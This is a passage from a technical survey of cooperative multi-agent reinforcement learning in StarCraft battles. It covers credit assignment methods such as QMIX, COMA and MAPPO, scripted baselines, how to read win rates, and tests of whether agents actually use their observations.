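The wasteful choice, in which both Marines shoot enemy 1, now appears as good as splitting their fire. The only individual values that can produce this table rank enemy 1 first for both Marines. Each Marine picks its highest-valued target, so both shoot enemy 1 and the pair collects 16 points instead of 28. Focus fire creates the reverse problem. When an enemy needs two shots to die, A should shoot the same target as B, so A's best choice again depends on B's.

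Rashid, Farquhar and colleagues (2020) analyse this kind of failure with abstract payoff tables in *Weighted QMIX*. In one, two agents with three actions each earn 8 if both choose their first action, lose 12 if only one does, and otherwise get 0. QMIX's best fit values the winning combination at −12, so the agents avoid it. This happens because the fit gives equal weight to errors on all nine combinations, eight of which are bad or mediocre. The researchers' correction gives less weight to errors on combinations that QMIX already values too highly. They prove that, with a small enough weight, the fit always ranks the best combination first. In the Marine example, such a weighting would favour the tables in which one Marine takes each enemy.

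The proof covers an idealised learner that tries every combination equally often. A real team mostly repeats what it already prefers, which can help or hurt. *MAVEN* (2019), which adds more systematic exploration to QMIX, concludes that the condition can make agents settle on poor behaviour early in training. Hu, Cui and colleagues (2025) are more hopeful about a version of QMIX without the condition. In *Beyond Monotonicity*, they prove that when agents mostly choose the action they currently rate best, training drifts away from any solution in which the individual favourites fail to add up to the best joint action, because such solutions are unstable. If agents explore purely at random, nothing pushes training away from these solutions.

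Their theorem assumes a single situation with a unique best joint action. It doesn't cover the overkill example, which has two best joint actions because it doesn't matter which Marine attacks which enemy. In a real battle, small differences in distance or reload time would usually break the tie.

### Comparing an action with its alternatives

The algorithms above learn values and derive the agents' behaviour from them. Actor-critic methods train the policy directly and use a critic only to evaluate its actions. The simplest version compares the outcome with the critic's prediction. Suppose each Marine in the opening example was equally likely to shoot its own enemy or step back. The critic then predicts 1.5 kills, two occur, and all three agents, including C, get +0.5.

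COMA, which Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, asks a narrower question about each agent. It holds the teammates' actions fixed and compares the agent's action with the average of what its policy might have done instead:

$$A^a = Q(s, \mathbf{u}) - b^a, \qquad b^a = \sum_{v} \pi^a(v \mid \tau^a)\, Q\big(s, (v, \mathbf{u}^{-a})\big)$$

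Here $b^a$ is that average, $v$ runs over the actions available to agent $a$, and $\mathbf{u}^{-a}$ is the actions of everyone else. Given that A and B both shot, stepping back was worth two kills for C and shooting was worth three, an average of 2.5. C stepped back, so its advantage is 2 − 2.5 = −0.5, and training makes that action less likely. The same calculation gives A and B +0.5 each. To limit computation, the critic takes the teammates' actions as input and produces one value for each action of a single agent. With five Marines and 12 actions each, that means 12 outputs instead of 12^5 = 248,832.

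COMA addresses credit assignment more directly than any other method here, but it did worse on SMAC than VDN, QMIX and even separate Q-learners in the comparison by Rashid and colleagues. One likely reason is that COMA learns only from battles just fought with its current policies, while the Q-learning methods store and reuse old battles. Giving COMA's critic a structure closer to QMIX's made little difference.

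MAPPO, the method that eventually overtook QMIX on many scenarios, is less elaborate. Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, adapted a standard single-agent algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), by giving its critic the global state. The policy maximises the average of

$$\min\big(\rho\, A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-c,\, 1+c)\, A\big), \qquad \rho = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(u^a \mid o^a)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(u^a \mid o^a)}$$

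plus a small bonus for keeping its choices varied. $A$ measures how much better things went than the critic expected, and $c$ limits how far one update can move the policy. Suppose an action had probability 0.10 and turned out well. With $c = 0.2$, the objective stops rewarding any increase beyond 0.12.

MAPPO does not isolate C's contribution, so in any single battle C still gets credit for its teammates' kills, and training relies on large amounts of data to average that out. SMAC's global state leaves out details such as which enemies a given unit can attack, and Yu and colleagues got better results on the harder scenarios when they gave the critic each agent's own observation as well.

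### The first demonstrations

The earliest reports of these tactics came from teams with more help than SMAC allows. Peng and colleagues' BiCNet passes information between agents in both directions before any of them acts. It also gives groups of nearby agents a common input, and its local reward reduces the credit problem before training starts.

BiCNet trained for 100,000 steps on each battle type and was tested in 100 games against StarCraft's built-in opponent. It won 92% of battles between two teams of five Marines, 71% with 15 Marines against 16, and 64% with 10 Marines against 13 Zerglings. Its lead over other methods was often small. With 15 Marines against 16, a rival communicating network won 68%, and 100 games are too few to show that 71% is a real improvement.

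The evidence for the tactics is a set of annotated screenshots. In one series, three Marines retreat when a Zealot attacks them and shoot again once they are safe, a tactic called hit and run, or kiting. In another, four Dragoons (ranged walkers) fight two Ultralisks, which strike at close range. The Dragoons under attack run away while another one shoots, and they switch roles when the enemy turns. Peng and colleagues call this a cover attack.

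They also varied the difficulty. With three Marines against one strengthened Zergling, the cover attack appeared only when the Zergling had more than 210 hit points, compared with the usual 35, and did 4 damage per hit. A weaker enemy presumably died before it could threaten anyone, so the Marines had nothing to gain from taking turns. Someone who wants a team to learn a tactic should therefore check that the team cannot win the battle without it.

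Peng and colleagues base their claim of "focus fire without overkill" on 15 Marines fighting 16. They set the group size to six and report that three to five Marines concentrated on each target while different groups chose different enemies. Some of that division comes from the grouping, which they describe as the key factor. The division also doesn't rule out wasted shots. A Marine dies after seven shots, so six Marines firing together would leave an undamaged one with 4 hit points. If all six fired again, five of those shots would be overkill. To avoid that, the group would have to split between volleys, and only a count of wasted damage over whole battles could show whether the team did so.

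In *StarCraft Micromanagement with Reinforcement Learning and Curriculum Transfer Learning*, Shao, Zhu and Zhao (2018) trained agents that did not communicate and that shared one network with a single hidden layer of 100 units. Each agent could move in one of eight directions or attack, and an attack always hit the enemy in range with the fewest hit points. Much of the focus fire they report is therefore built into the available actions.

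Hit and run can more plausibly be called emergent in their study, because it has no action or reward term of its own. The reward was damage dealt minus damage received, with a penalty of 10 for dying and 0.5 for moving in a direction with no other units. Three Goliaths, armoured walkers with long-range guns, faced six Zealots. The Goliaths won none of the first 1,400 battles, but they won all their test battles after about 3,000.

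Curriculum training starts a team on easier battles. Goliaths trained first against Zealots went on to beat 20 Zerglings every time, while a team trained from scratch was still winning less than 60% of the time after 4,000 battles. To prepare for 10 Marines against 13 Zerglings, a team trained on 5 against 6, 8 against 10 and then 8 against 12. It won 97% of its battles, compared with the 64% that Peng and colleagues reported for BiCNet, although the two systems had different actions and rewards. BiCNet did better with 20 Marines against 30 Zerglings, winning 100% to the other system's 92.4%.

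Shao and colleagues list two remaining problems. Some Goliaths moved back and forth and did not join a fight in time to help the others, and units tended to drift to the edge of the map to avoid the enemy. A team can have both problems and still have a high win rate, and a replay chosen to show hit and run would not include them.

### Why independent learners did so well

By 2020 most new algorithms used some form of global information in training. In *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?*, Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues (2020) tested IPPO, in which each agent's critic uses only that agent's own observations. IPPO beat QMIX on corridor, 6h_vs_8z and 3s5z_vs_3s6z, three of the hardest scenarios.

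Without PPO's clipping, the same agents did badly on all six scenarios in a follow-up test, and lowering the learning rate did not help. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues suggest that clipping suppresses disastrous updates. That would matter especially for a team, because each agent's teammates are part of its environment, and a sudden change in one agent's policy makes what the others have learned out of date.

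It is unclear how agents that learn separately come to fight together. One possible explanation is that SMAC requires little coordination within a single step. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues propose that agents in a battle can replace one hard simultaneous choice with a sequence of easier ones. If two Marines shoot an enemy that one shot would have killed, both can see that it is dead and switch targets half a second later. Another explanation is that the agents were never fully independent, because they all used the same network and so started with the same behavior and changed together.

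Yu and colleagues' results are relevant to both. The table gives the median percentage of battles won over six training runs of up to 10 million steps each. The last column shows results for MAPPO with a separate policy and critic for each agent.

| Scenario | MAPPO | IPPO | QMIX | MAPPO, separate networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2s3z | 100 | 100 | 95.3 | 99.1 |
| 3s_vs_5z | 100 | 100 | 98.4 | 93.8 |
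| corridor | 100 | 98.4 | 84.4 | 82.2 |
| 5m_vs_6m | 89.1 | 87.5 | 75.8 | 44.4 |
| MMM2 | 90.6 | 86.7 | 87.5 | 13.0 |
| 6h_vs_8z | 88.3 | 84.4 | 9.4 | 11.4 |
| 27m_vs_30m | 93.8 | 69.5 | 39.1 | not tested |

The first explanation fits the results on the easier scenarios well. On 2s3z and 3s_vs_5z, agents with separate networks won nearly as often as agents that shared one, so those battles can be won without sharing. MAPPO and IPPO also performed almost equally well, which suggests that agents rarely need information found only in the global state, except perhaps on 27m_vs_30m, the largest battle.

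Independent learning does less well in some other games, so IPPO's success on SMAC is partly due to features of SMAC. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own, IPPO matched MAPPO with two players (24.00 points to 23.89) but fell behind with five (20.75 to 23.04). IPPO also failed in a simple hunting game that penalizes the team when only some members attack.

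On the harder scenarios, giving each unit its own network instead of sharing weights cut MAPPO's win rate from 90.6% to 13.0% on MMM2 and from 88.3% to 11.4% on 6h_vs_8z. This doesn't prove that sharing weights helps units coordinate, because it also gives the network more training data. With six Hydralisks, a shared network learns from six units in every battle, while each separate network learns from one. Training the separate networks on six times as many battles would help to distinguish the two effects. If the separate networks caught up, the main benefit of sharing would be faster learning.

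Sharing weights is also not enough by itself, since the version of IPPO without clipping shared them too and failed. Both explanations are probably right: many SMAC battles need only modest coordination, and a shared network lets a stable algorithm learn it within the usual training budget. In this literature, "independent" describes the critic's input, and agents described this way can still learn from each other's experience.

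### Which algorithms lead

MAPPO or IPPO with shared weights is the safest starting point for training a team on SMAC. In Yu and colleagues' comparison, they matched or beat QMIX on nearly every scenario after the same number of steps, and the largest gaps came on 6h_vs_8z and 27m_vs_30m. The comparison doesn't show whether QMIX's condition caused the gap on 27m_vs_30m, where 27 Marines have many chances to waste shots, because the algorithms differ in several other ways and Yu and colleagues did not measure overkill.

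Researchers are still developing value-based methods. Hu and colleagues report that their version of QMIX without the condition consistently beats the versions that keep it, both on payoff tables and on harder multi-agent benchmarks. The comparison covers only QMIX variants, so it does not show that the new method beats MAPPO. MAPPO remains a base for new systems, such as the 2026 work on simulated fighter aircraft. Neither family has replaced the other, and a team that needs one particular tactic may benefit more from a well-chosen battle or curriculum than from a different algorithm.

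### How training fails

A falling or flat win rate does not reveal what went wrong. The logs of individual battles usually do.

| What the logs show | Likely failure |
|---|---|
| Battles end quickly, and the team fires few shots | The agents have learned nothing useful yet |
| Battles run long or time out, with few shots and little allied damage | The team has learned to flee |
| One unit fires far less than its teammates | A lazy agent, or one that joins fights late |
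| Return climbs to about half the maximum, but the win rate stays near zero | The team trades damage well but cannot finish the battle |
| Some training runs win almost always and others almost never | Success depends on lucky exploration |
| The win rate stalls at a low level in every run | Updates are too large, or exploration never finds the winning tactic |

Teams often go through a stage of fleeing. Shao and colleagues saw their Goliaths die quickly at first, then learn that taking damage reduces their reward and run away, which made battles much longer. Later the units discovered that attacking earns reward, and finally they balanced attacking with avoiding damage. A team can get stuck fleeing if the reward includes a heavy penalty for losses, since a unit that never fights never loses health. SMAC's default reward has no such penalty. A fleeing team there earns close to nothing but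 loses nothing, and it may take a long time to find anything better through random actions.

Luck in exploration makes results vary between runs. IPPO's median win rate on 6h_vs_8z was 84.4%, but the standard deviation across its six runs was 33 points, so at least one run must have ended far below the median. A single successful run, or a video from one, is weak evidence of how reliably an algorithm produces a tactic.

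Several failures come from settings that work well for a single agent. PPO normally reuses each batch of experience many times, but Yu and colleagues found that this harms teams. With 15 passes over each batch, MAPPO, the multi-agent version of PPO, settled on poor policies, especially on the MMM2 and corridor maps, while 5 or 10 passes worked well. When they split each batch into four parts, it could not solve any of the scenarios they selected for that test. They recommend a clipping limit below 0.2 and large batches.

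In most SMAC scenarios, a unit is dead for about 20% of the steps. During those steps, its agent's critic receives an odd mixture of zeros and current information about the rest of the battle. When Yu and colleagues replaced this input with zeros and the agent's number, win rates improved and the critic became more accurate.

Details like these can affect results more than the choice of algorithm. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues reported MAPPO win rates, taken from another group's benchmark, of 0% on corridor and about 9% on 6h_vs_8z after 10 million steps. Yu and colleagues' MAPPO won 100% and 88.3% on the same maps. Both versions trained a PPO policy with a critic that uses global information. A report that an algorithm "cannot learn" a tactic therefore counts against the algorithm only if it gives the settings, the critic's input and the number of runs.

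## Choosing scripted baselines and reading a win rate

A table that ranks MAPPO above QMIX shows which algorithm trains the stronger team, but not whether ten lines of hand-written code would have won as often. To test that, a researcher has a script control the same allied units against the same enemy.

These experiments use two scripts. The scripted opponent controls the enemy and sets the difficulty. The scripted baseline controls the allied side, and its win rate is the figure the learned team has to beat. The meaning of an 80% win rate for the learned team therefore depends on the baseline. If a script that always attacks the closest enemy wins 85% of its battles, training has gained nothing over that rule. If the script wins only 5%, the team has learned something the rule lacks.

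### Five rules for the allied side

Usunier and colleagues compared their learned controllers with five ways of running the allied army.

| Rule | Orders to each allied unit |
|---|---|
| Random target | Attack a randomly chosen enemy until it dies |
| No orders | None; the game's built-in AI controls the unit |
| Closest | Attack the nearest enemy |
| Weakest | Attack the weakest enemy, breaking ties by distance from the centre of the allied group |
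| No overkill | As "weakest", but choose another enemy once enough allies have targeted the first, and then keep that target |

The "closest" rule produces some focus fire without any planning. Ground units cannot overlap, so in a crowded fight several allies share the same nearest enemy, but rarely all of them. The rule also suits hand-to-hand fighters because they spend less time walking. "Weakest" can send a whole army after one enemy and waste most of its shots. "No overkill" counts the attackers to prevent this, but it works poorly if an attacker dies before dealing its share of the damage. "No orders" shows how the battle goes when nothing controls the allies. They defend while the enemy walks towards them, which should give the allies an advantage when the armies are equal.

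The researchers trained three controllers, using a deep Q-network (DQN), a policy-gradient method and their own "zero-order" method. The zero-order method randomly changes the last layer of the network before each battle and keeps the change until the battle ends, so the units try out one consistent plan instead of random moves. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 test battles that each rule or controller won.

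| Battle | Random | No orders | Closest | Weakest | No overkill | DQN | Policy gradient | Zero-order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 Dragoons and 3 Zealots, both sides | 14 | 49 | 67 | 83 | 50 | 61 | 69 | 90 |
| 5 Marines vs 5 | 49 | 84 | 94 | 96 | 83 | 99 | 92 | 100 |
| 15 Marines vs 16 | 0 | 81 | 81 | 10 | 68 | 13 | 19 | 79 |
| 15 Wraiths vs 17 | 19 | 10 | 20 | 2 | 12 | 16 | 14 | 49 |

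In the mixed battle, the zero-order controller beat the best rule by seven points. The gap is modest, but too large to be luck over 1,000 battles. The other two controllers did worse than the "weakest" rule.

With five Marines on each side, the zero-order controller won every battle, but the "weakest" baseline won 96% and Marines without orders won 84%. Equal armies therefore don't imply a baseline win rate of 50%.

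With 15 Marines against 16, the zero-order controller did no better than Marines without orders, since the two-point difference is about what chance alone would produce. The other two controllers did far worse than both. DQN had learned to focus its fire, but its Marines bumped into each other trying to reach the same target. The "weakest" rule's win rate fell from 96% to 10% because overkill hurts a larger army far more.

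The Wraith battle is the clearest success for learning: the zero-order controller won 49% of battles and the best rule won 20%. DQN and the policy-gradient controller did no better than random targeting. The policy-gradient controller learned to send all 15 Wraiths after one enemy, although six shots are enough to kill it. The zero-order controller spread its fire more, but it still assigned more than six Wraiths to a target.

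The 49% win rate with Wraiths is better evidence of learned skill than the 100% win rate with five Marines, because the best scripted rule won only 20% of the Wraith battles but 96% of the Marine battles.

Usunier and colleagues also tested the controllers with army sizes they had not trained on. The zero-order controller trained on 15 Marines against 16 won 80% of battles with 15 a side and 82% with 18 a side, compared with 97% and 98% for the best rules. With 18 against 20, it won 17%, while Marines without orders won 63%. The Wraith controller generalised much better, winning 76% with 18 against 20, compared with 71% for the best rule. These comparisons slightly favour the rules, because the researchers picked the best of five for each battle after seeing the results. But the large gaps for Marines suggest that this controller was overfitted to one army size, which cannot happen to a fixed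 rule.

### Baselines after 2016

When Samvelyan and colleagues introduced SMAC in 2019, they kept one allied script, which attacks the closest enemy and never won on nine of the 14 scenarios. This is weak evidence that scripts cannot win there, because that script can neither kite nor avoid overkill, and the choice of rule can matter a great deal. In the 2016 battle of 15 Marines against 16, win rates ranged from 0% to 81% depending on the rule.

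Several later papers compare learned methods only with each other. The SMAC win-rate table in *Transformer World Model for Sample Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes seven learned methods and no scripted baseline. On 2m_vs_1z, where two Marines fight one Zealot, the paper's new method wins 98% of battles after 50,000 training steps, and the others win 41% to 95%. *MARPO* (2025) lists QMIX and MAPPO as its strong baselines on SMAC-HARD, the version of SMAC with varied opponents.

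*SMAC-Hard* (Deng, Yu and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to write scripts for both sides and improve them against each other. The researchers kept the enemy scripts as opponents, but their results table lists five learning algorithms and leaves out the allied scripts, which were available. These few papers show that a paper can report state-of-the-art results without comparing them with even one scripted rule, though they are not a survey of the field.

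### Scripts written by language models

Researchers may have left scripts out partly because good ones took expert effort to write. Language models have made them easier to write. In *SMAC-R1*, Deng, Ma and colleagues (2024) built a loop in which one copy of a coding model plans tactics, a second writes them as a Python program, and a third suggests changes based on the results of test battles. They tested the final scripts in ten battles on each of 23 SMAC scenarios. The scripts won all ten battles on 17 scenarios, nine on two more, and none on the other four (5m_vs_6m, 3s5z_vs_3s6z, MMM2 and 6h_vs_8z). Each successful script took between 2 and 35 rounds of coding.

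These results change how to interpret some of the learned ones. The language model's script won every battle on 2m_vs_1z, where win rates from 41% to 98% had been treated as a measure of progress in the 2025 comparison of seven learned methods. It also won every battle on 3s_vs_5z, where the 2019 script had won none. On 5m_vs_6m, MMM2 and 6h_vs_8z, however, MAPPO wins about 90% of battles, so those scenarios are much better for showing what training adds.

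Deng and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train a smaller language model to write better scripts. That model wrote almost 4,000 scripts for each scenario. The best script for MMM2 won 70% of its battles, but no script for 5m_vs_6m or 6h_vs_8z won any.

The comparison has two weaknesses. First, ten battles is a small sample, since a script that wins three battles in four would still win all ten about 6% of the time. Second, the scripts have advantages that SMAC teams lack. One program commands the whole army through python-sc2, a package for writing StarCraft II programs, and the prompts give the model both armies' starting positions and where the enemy will march. Such a script can show that a battle is easy for a central commander with good information, but it does not compete with decentralised agents on equal terms.

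Zhang, Cui and colleagues removed much of that advantage in *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?* (2026). They gave OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-6 Astra, the source code of each environment and had it write a program that plays using the same observations and actions as the learned agents. Codex could run test battles and revise its program, but it did not see the final test results. They report that such programs matched or beat conventional reinforcement learning across a set of benchmarks that includes SMAC, with far less experience of the environment.

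Beating only an "attack the closest enemy" script is weak evidence that a learned team needed training. A stronger script can show that winning the battle doesn't require learning, but it doesn't undermine a claim that a tactic emerged. The prompts in SMAC-R1 suggest focus fire and kiting by name, so those tactics are not emergent in the scripts, whereas a team that learned them from a general reward may well have discovered them for itself.

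### Mixing scripts with learning

Some systems learn when to use each of several hand-written tactics. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in StarCraft Micromanagement with Influence Maps and Cluster-Based Scripts* (Bai, Li and colleagues, 2026), the system uses one learned table to decide how many groups to split the army into, and other tables to choose one of eleven scripts for each group. The scripts include attacking the nearest enemy, retreating, luring enemies away and, as deliberate distractors, acting at random and doing nothing.

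This hybrid won between 92.5% and 100% of its test battles in six scenarios with four or eight Marines a side. The researchers compared it with six learning algorithms, including MAPPO, which won every test battle. The comparison does not list any of the eleven scripts separately. If "attack the nearest enemy" alone won 95%, learning to switch between scripts would have added very little.

A hybrid that learns to choose among scripts needs to be compared with each script used alone for the whole battle and with a random choice among them. The single scripts measure what the hand-written tactics contribute, and the random choice tests whether the learned choice matters. Any focus fire by such a system comes at least partly from its designers, who wrote it into the scripts.

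### What the enemy script does

A baseline and a learned team can both look strong because the enemy is weak. Samvelyan and colleagues describe SMAC's enemy as the game's built-in AI, and SMAC has a setting for its difficulty. The SMAClite paper reports doubts that this setting had any effect, because the enemy units seemed to behave very simply.

To test whether the difficulty level affects the enemy units, Michalski and colleagues had allied agents choose random actions on the maps MMM2, 2c_vs_64zg and corridor. They changed the difficulty level while keeping the random seed fixed. The enemy units behaved identically every time, and the agents' rewards matched to at least the tenth decimal place. The behaviour and rewards also stayed the same when the researchers removed the AI player, leaving no player in control of the enemy units.

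In SMAC, the built-in AI almost certainly never gives the enemy units any orders. Their only order comes from a script in each map file, which tells them to "attack-move", that is, to walk to a given point, usually where the allied units start, and attack anything they meet on the way.

A random team loses quickly, so the experiment could have missed orders that the AI gives only in longer or unusual battles. But Deng and colleagues' SMAC-HARD paper describes the same attack-move order in the map files, which makes this less likely.

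Deng and colleagues report that each enemy unit attacks a nearby allied unit in its sight range according to a changing priority called a "hate value". On 2m_vs_1z, the Zealot turns towards whichever Marine is attacking it, so the two Marines can take turns shooting while it walks back and forth between them. A team that does this can win almost every time without either Marine learning to retreat carefully from an enemy that keeps chasing it. When the researchers made the Zealot stick to one Marine, all five of their learning algorithms had a 0% win rate.

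SMAC's default enemy units follow one order and target automatically, so describing a win over them as beating the game's "very difficult" AI overstates the result.

Enemies also differ between studies. In *Growing Action Spaces* (2019), armies of 50 to 100 units fight an enemy that holds its position until an allied unit comes into range, then focuses its fire on the closest one. The allied team has to find and attack this enemy, whereas in SMAC the enemy comes to the allied team. Win rates from the two studies therefore measure performance on different tasks, even though both use StarCraft battles.

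### What a win rate leaves out

A win counts the same whether one ally survives or all of them do. Bai and colleagues report average final scores alongside win rates. In one of their four-against-four Marine battles, teams trained with VDN and MAPPO both won every test battle, but VDN's average score was 27.1 and MAPPO's was 64.5. When several methods win nearly every battle, the win rate can't rank them, but a measure of how well they won may.

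Two teams with the same result may also have worked together in very different ways. Cardei, Landers and Doryab (2026), in *Coordination Matters*, measured how often this happens, though not in StarCraft. Their main environment is a grid on which agents choose tasks, travel to them and carry them out. If several agents choose the same task at once, the nearest one gets it and the others lose a step. The researchers counted these clashes and the steps lost to them.

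The study trained nine kinds of learning algorithm, including VDN, QMIX, IPPO and MAPPO, and compared pairs of trained methods on the same version of the task. In 121 of 276 pairs, average returns differed by no more than 1%. But in 38 of those 121, one method lost at least twice as many steps to clashes as the other, and in 31, one method had at least twice as many clashes. These ratios can exaggerate small differences, because one clash against two counts the same as fifty against a hundred.

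In one experiment, Cardei and colleagues added a training penalty for agents that lost a clash. The clash rate fell by 11.7% for QMIX and by 3.8% for independent Q-learners, while the return on the original task changed by less than 0.4%. In this environment, a researcher looking only at the return would not have noticed that the agents were coordinating better.

Fewer clashes can mean that a team is doing less. In a warehouse environment with four robots, robots trained with IPPO got in each other's way about 14 times as often as robots trained with MAPPO, but they also made more than 20 times as many deliveries. The MAPPO robots rarely blocked each other because they were doing very little. Similarly, a SMAC team that runs away shows little overkill because it fires few shots.

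It is uncertain how far these results carry over to StarCraft. Two agents that choose the same task in the grid environment always waste effort, but two Marines may be right to choose the same enemy. Overkill is the closer equivalent to a clash. It may also affect the outcome more than a clash does, because an enemy that survives an extra volley can kill an ally and weaken the team for the rest of the battle. Measuring overkill and win rates for many SMAC teams would settle the question.

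### A procedure for a fair comparison

1. Read the enemy's script and report what it does, including its orders, how it picks targets and whether it waits or advances. A difficulty label is not enough.

2. Run several scripts on the allied side. A reasonable set is attack-move, closest, weakest and no overkill, with a kiting rule where allied units have longer range or move faster. To support a claim that the battle requires learning, add the best script that a current language model can write.

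3. Give the scripts the same observations and actions as the learned team. Some rules need more. SMAC agents have no attack-move action, for example, so that baseline has to send its orders directly to the game. Label such scripts clearly as having extra information or control.

4. Choose the best script for each scenario in one set of battles and measure its win rate in another. Do the same when choosing among saved versions of the learned team. Otherwise the winner's score includes the luck that helped it win the selection.

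5. Run enough battles and enough training runs. At a true win rate of 80%, the standard error is about 7 percentage points over 32 battles and 1.3 points over 1,000. A fixed script varies only from battle to battle, but a learned team also varies from one training run to the next, so repeating the battles with one trained team is not enough. *Multi-level Advantage Credit Assignment for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a t-test to compare the best method in each task with every other and marks all those it cannot distinguish from the best. With only a few runs, a failure to find a difference does not show that two methods are equal.

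6. For each scenario, print the learned team's win rate next to that of the best script. For both, also report how much allied health remains after a win and the counts for the tactic in question, such as wasted damage or hits taken per shot.

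## Checking whether the agents respond to what they see

A team can beat every script while carrying out the same orders at the same moments in every battle. Its focus fire would then be a memorised sequence of actions. Researchers call this an open-loop policy, one whose only inputs are the time step and the agent's identity. A closed-loop policy also uses what the agent observes. Ellis and colleagues trained teams of both kinds on the original SMAC maps to find out how often a memorised sequence is enough to win.

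### The open-loop test

1. Train a normal, "sighted" team. Give its agents the usual observation plus the current time step, so that both teams know the time.
2. Train a "blind" team with the same algorithm, network and reward, but give each agent only its own number and the time step. The critic can still use the global state, because it plays no part in the test battles.
3. Repeat the training several times for each team and compare the win rates map by map.

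If the blind team wins as often as the sighted one, winning on that map doesn't require any information about the battle. If the blind team loses, the sighted agents are probably using their observations, but the blind team may have lost for another reason, such as poor exploration.

The blind teams in this experiment still received some information about the game. SMAC gives each agent a list of the actions that are currently legal, and attacking an enemy is legal only when that enemy is within range. The program removes illegal actions before the agent chooses, and Ellis and colleagues kept this filter for both teams. Suppose a blind network always ranks enemy 1 above enemy 2, and enemy 2 above enemy 3. With all three in range, its unit will attack enemy 1 until it dies, then enemy 2, then enemy 3. The unit changes targets only because the filter removes dead enemies from its options, so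 the filter may account for some of the blind teams' success. A stricter test would remove the filter and treat an illegal choice as doing nothing.

### Why a memorised sequence can win

Every battle in a SMAC scenario starts with the same units in the same places. Suppose that the next state also depends only on the present state and the team's actions, with no randomness:

$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, \mathbf{u}_t)$$

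If a game has no randomness and always starts in the same state, that state and the team's joint actions determine every later state. If the team also always follows the same plan, an agent can work out the state from the time step alone. A researcher could run the best possible policy once, record each unit's action at each step, and replay the actions to win every time.

SMAC's battles vary slightly, but some features of the game help a plan work despite the differences. Enemy 3 is the same unit in every battle and starts in the same place, so "attack enemy 3 from step 14" always means the same thing. A unit that is slightly out of range when ordered to attack walks up to its target.

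Five Marines that have memorised the same plan can also coordinate without observing each other or exchanging messages. Partial observability and decentralised control, which make a Dec-POMDP hard in theory, then matter very little.

### Which maps a blind team can win

With MAPPO, the blind teams' results were indistinguishable from the sighted teams' on four maps: 2s3z, 3s5z, 1c3s5z and bane_vs_bane. On 8m_vs_9m and 27m_vs_30m, the blind teams still had high win rates, but the sighted teams did much better.

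Ellis and colleagues then trained blind QMIX teams on the maps that blind MAPPO teams had not fully solved. These teams performed well on MMM2 and on 2c_vs_64zg, where the blind MAPPO teams had learned nothing. A blind team's failure under one algorithm therefore does not prove that a map requires agents to see.

Neither algorithm found a good blind policy on corridor, 5m_vs_6m, 6h_vs_8z or 3s5z_vs_3s6z. The language-model scripts in *SMAC-R1* lost all ten test battles on each of four maps, including the last three of these. Among the original maps, these three are the best places to look for tactics that respond to the battle.

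The result weakens some of the evidence from selected replays. *QFree* shows frames from MMM2 in which a team attacks the enemy's healer first, but a blind team could produce the same frames by memorising the healer's number and the step at which to attack it.

### Predicting the team's value from the clock

In a companion test, Ellis and colleagues recorded 12,288 battles for each trained QMIX team. They then trained a new network to predict $Q_{tot}$, the team's estimate of its future return, with some or all of the features hidden. With everything hidden, the new network had little information beyond the number of steps that had passed. The table gives the network's typical error (the root-mean-square error) as a share of the average value.

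| Map | Nothing hidden | Everything hidden | Blind teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27m_vs_30m | 3.6% | 5.1% | won often |
| 8m_vs_9m | 3.6% | 6.1% | won often |
| 2c_vs_64zg | 1.8% | 7.2% | did well with QMIX, failed with MAPPO |
| corridor | 3.7% | 7.8% | failed |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 4.1% | 8.7% | failed |
| 6h_vs_8z | 5.2% | 12% | failed |
| 5m_vs_6m | 14% | 21% | failed |

Ellis and colleagues take the low errors as evidence that SMAC's observations add little information beyond the current timestep. The differences between maps support this interpretation, because the four maps with the largest errors are the four where blind teams failed.

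The size of the error is a less reliable guide. On corridor, the time step alone predicts the team's value to within about 8%, yet no blind team learned to win there. A team that wins most of its battles collects reward at a similar pace each time, so the remaining reward can be roughly estimated from the time step. Choosing between two targets requires more precision, because their values may differ by much less than 8%. A low error therefore shows that battles unfold in a similar way, but not that the agents could choose their actions without observations.

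Hiding one group of features at a time shows which groups the value depends on. On 2c_vs_64zg, hiding only the enemies' health raised the error from 1.8% to 5.5%, while hiding all ally features raised it only to 1.9%. The value of that battle depends mostly on how much of the Zergling swarm is left.

### A rehearsed plan is not adaptation

Agents that follow a memorised plan can still coordinate. If five Marines all attack enemy 3 from step 14 and enemy 5 from step 19, they are focusing their fire, and the plan can also divide their shots to avoid overkill. The agents still had to find the plan during training, and Ellis and colleagues accept that this may be difficult.

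But the orders in the plan stay the same even if an ally dies early or enemy 3 starts further north. When every battle is alike, a team following such a plan can produce the same logs as a team that adapts, so counts of focus fire, overkill or kiting cannot distinguish the two. A team that ignores what it sees may therefore have learned to focus its fire, but it has not learned to choose the weakest enemy.

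A blind team's success shows that the map can be won without observations, but a sighted team may still be using them. To check, a researcher can replace the trained sighted team's observations at each step with ones recorded at the same step of a different battle. If the win rate does not drop, the team is not using the details of the current battle. Recorded observations are better than zeros for this test because in SMAC a row of zeros means that a unit is dead or out of sight.

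The problem extends beyond StarCraft. *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (2025) concludes that many common benchmarks do not require agents to act on what they observe or to remember earlier observations, and calls for benchmarks that do.

### Random armies and starting positions

SMACv2 draws a new army before each battle so that a fixed plan no longer works. All units in an army come from one race. Each race has two common unit types, drawn 45% of the time each, and a special type drawn 10% of the time. A Protoss army consists of Stalkers, Zealots and an occasional Colossus, which is rare because it is so powerful that it would otherwise decide most battles. A five-unit army has 243 possible line-ups if the order of the units counts, and none of them appears in more than about 1.8% of battles.

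The enemy gets the same unit types as the allies, plus some extra random units if the armies differ in size. The starting positions are random too. In "reflect" battles, the allies appear at random points on one side of the map, and the enemies mirror them on the other. In "surround" battles, the allies start in the centre, with enemies along the four diagonals.

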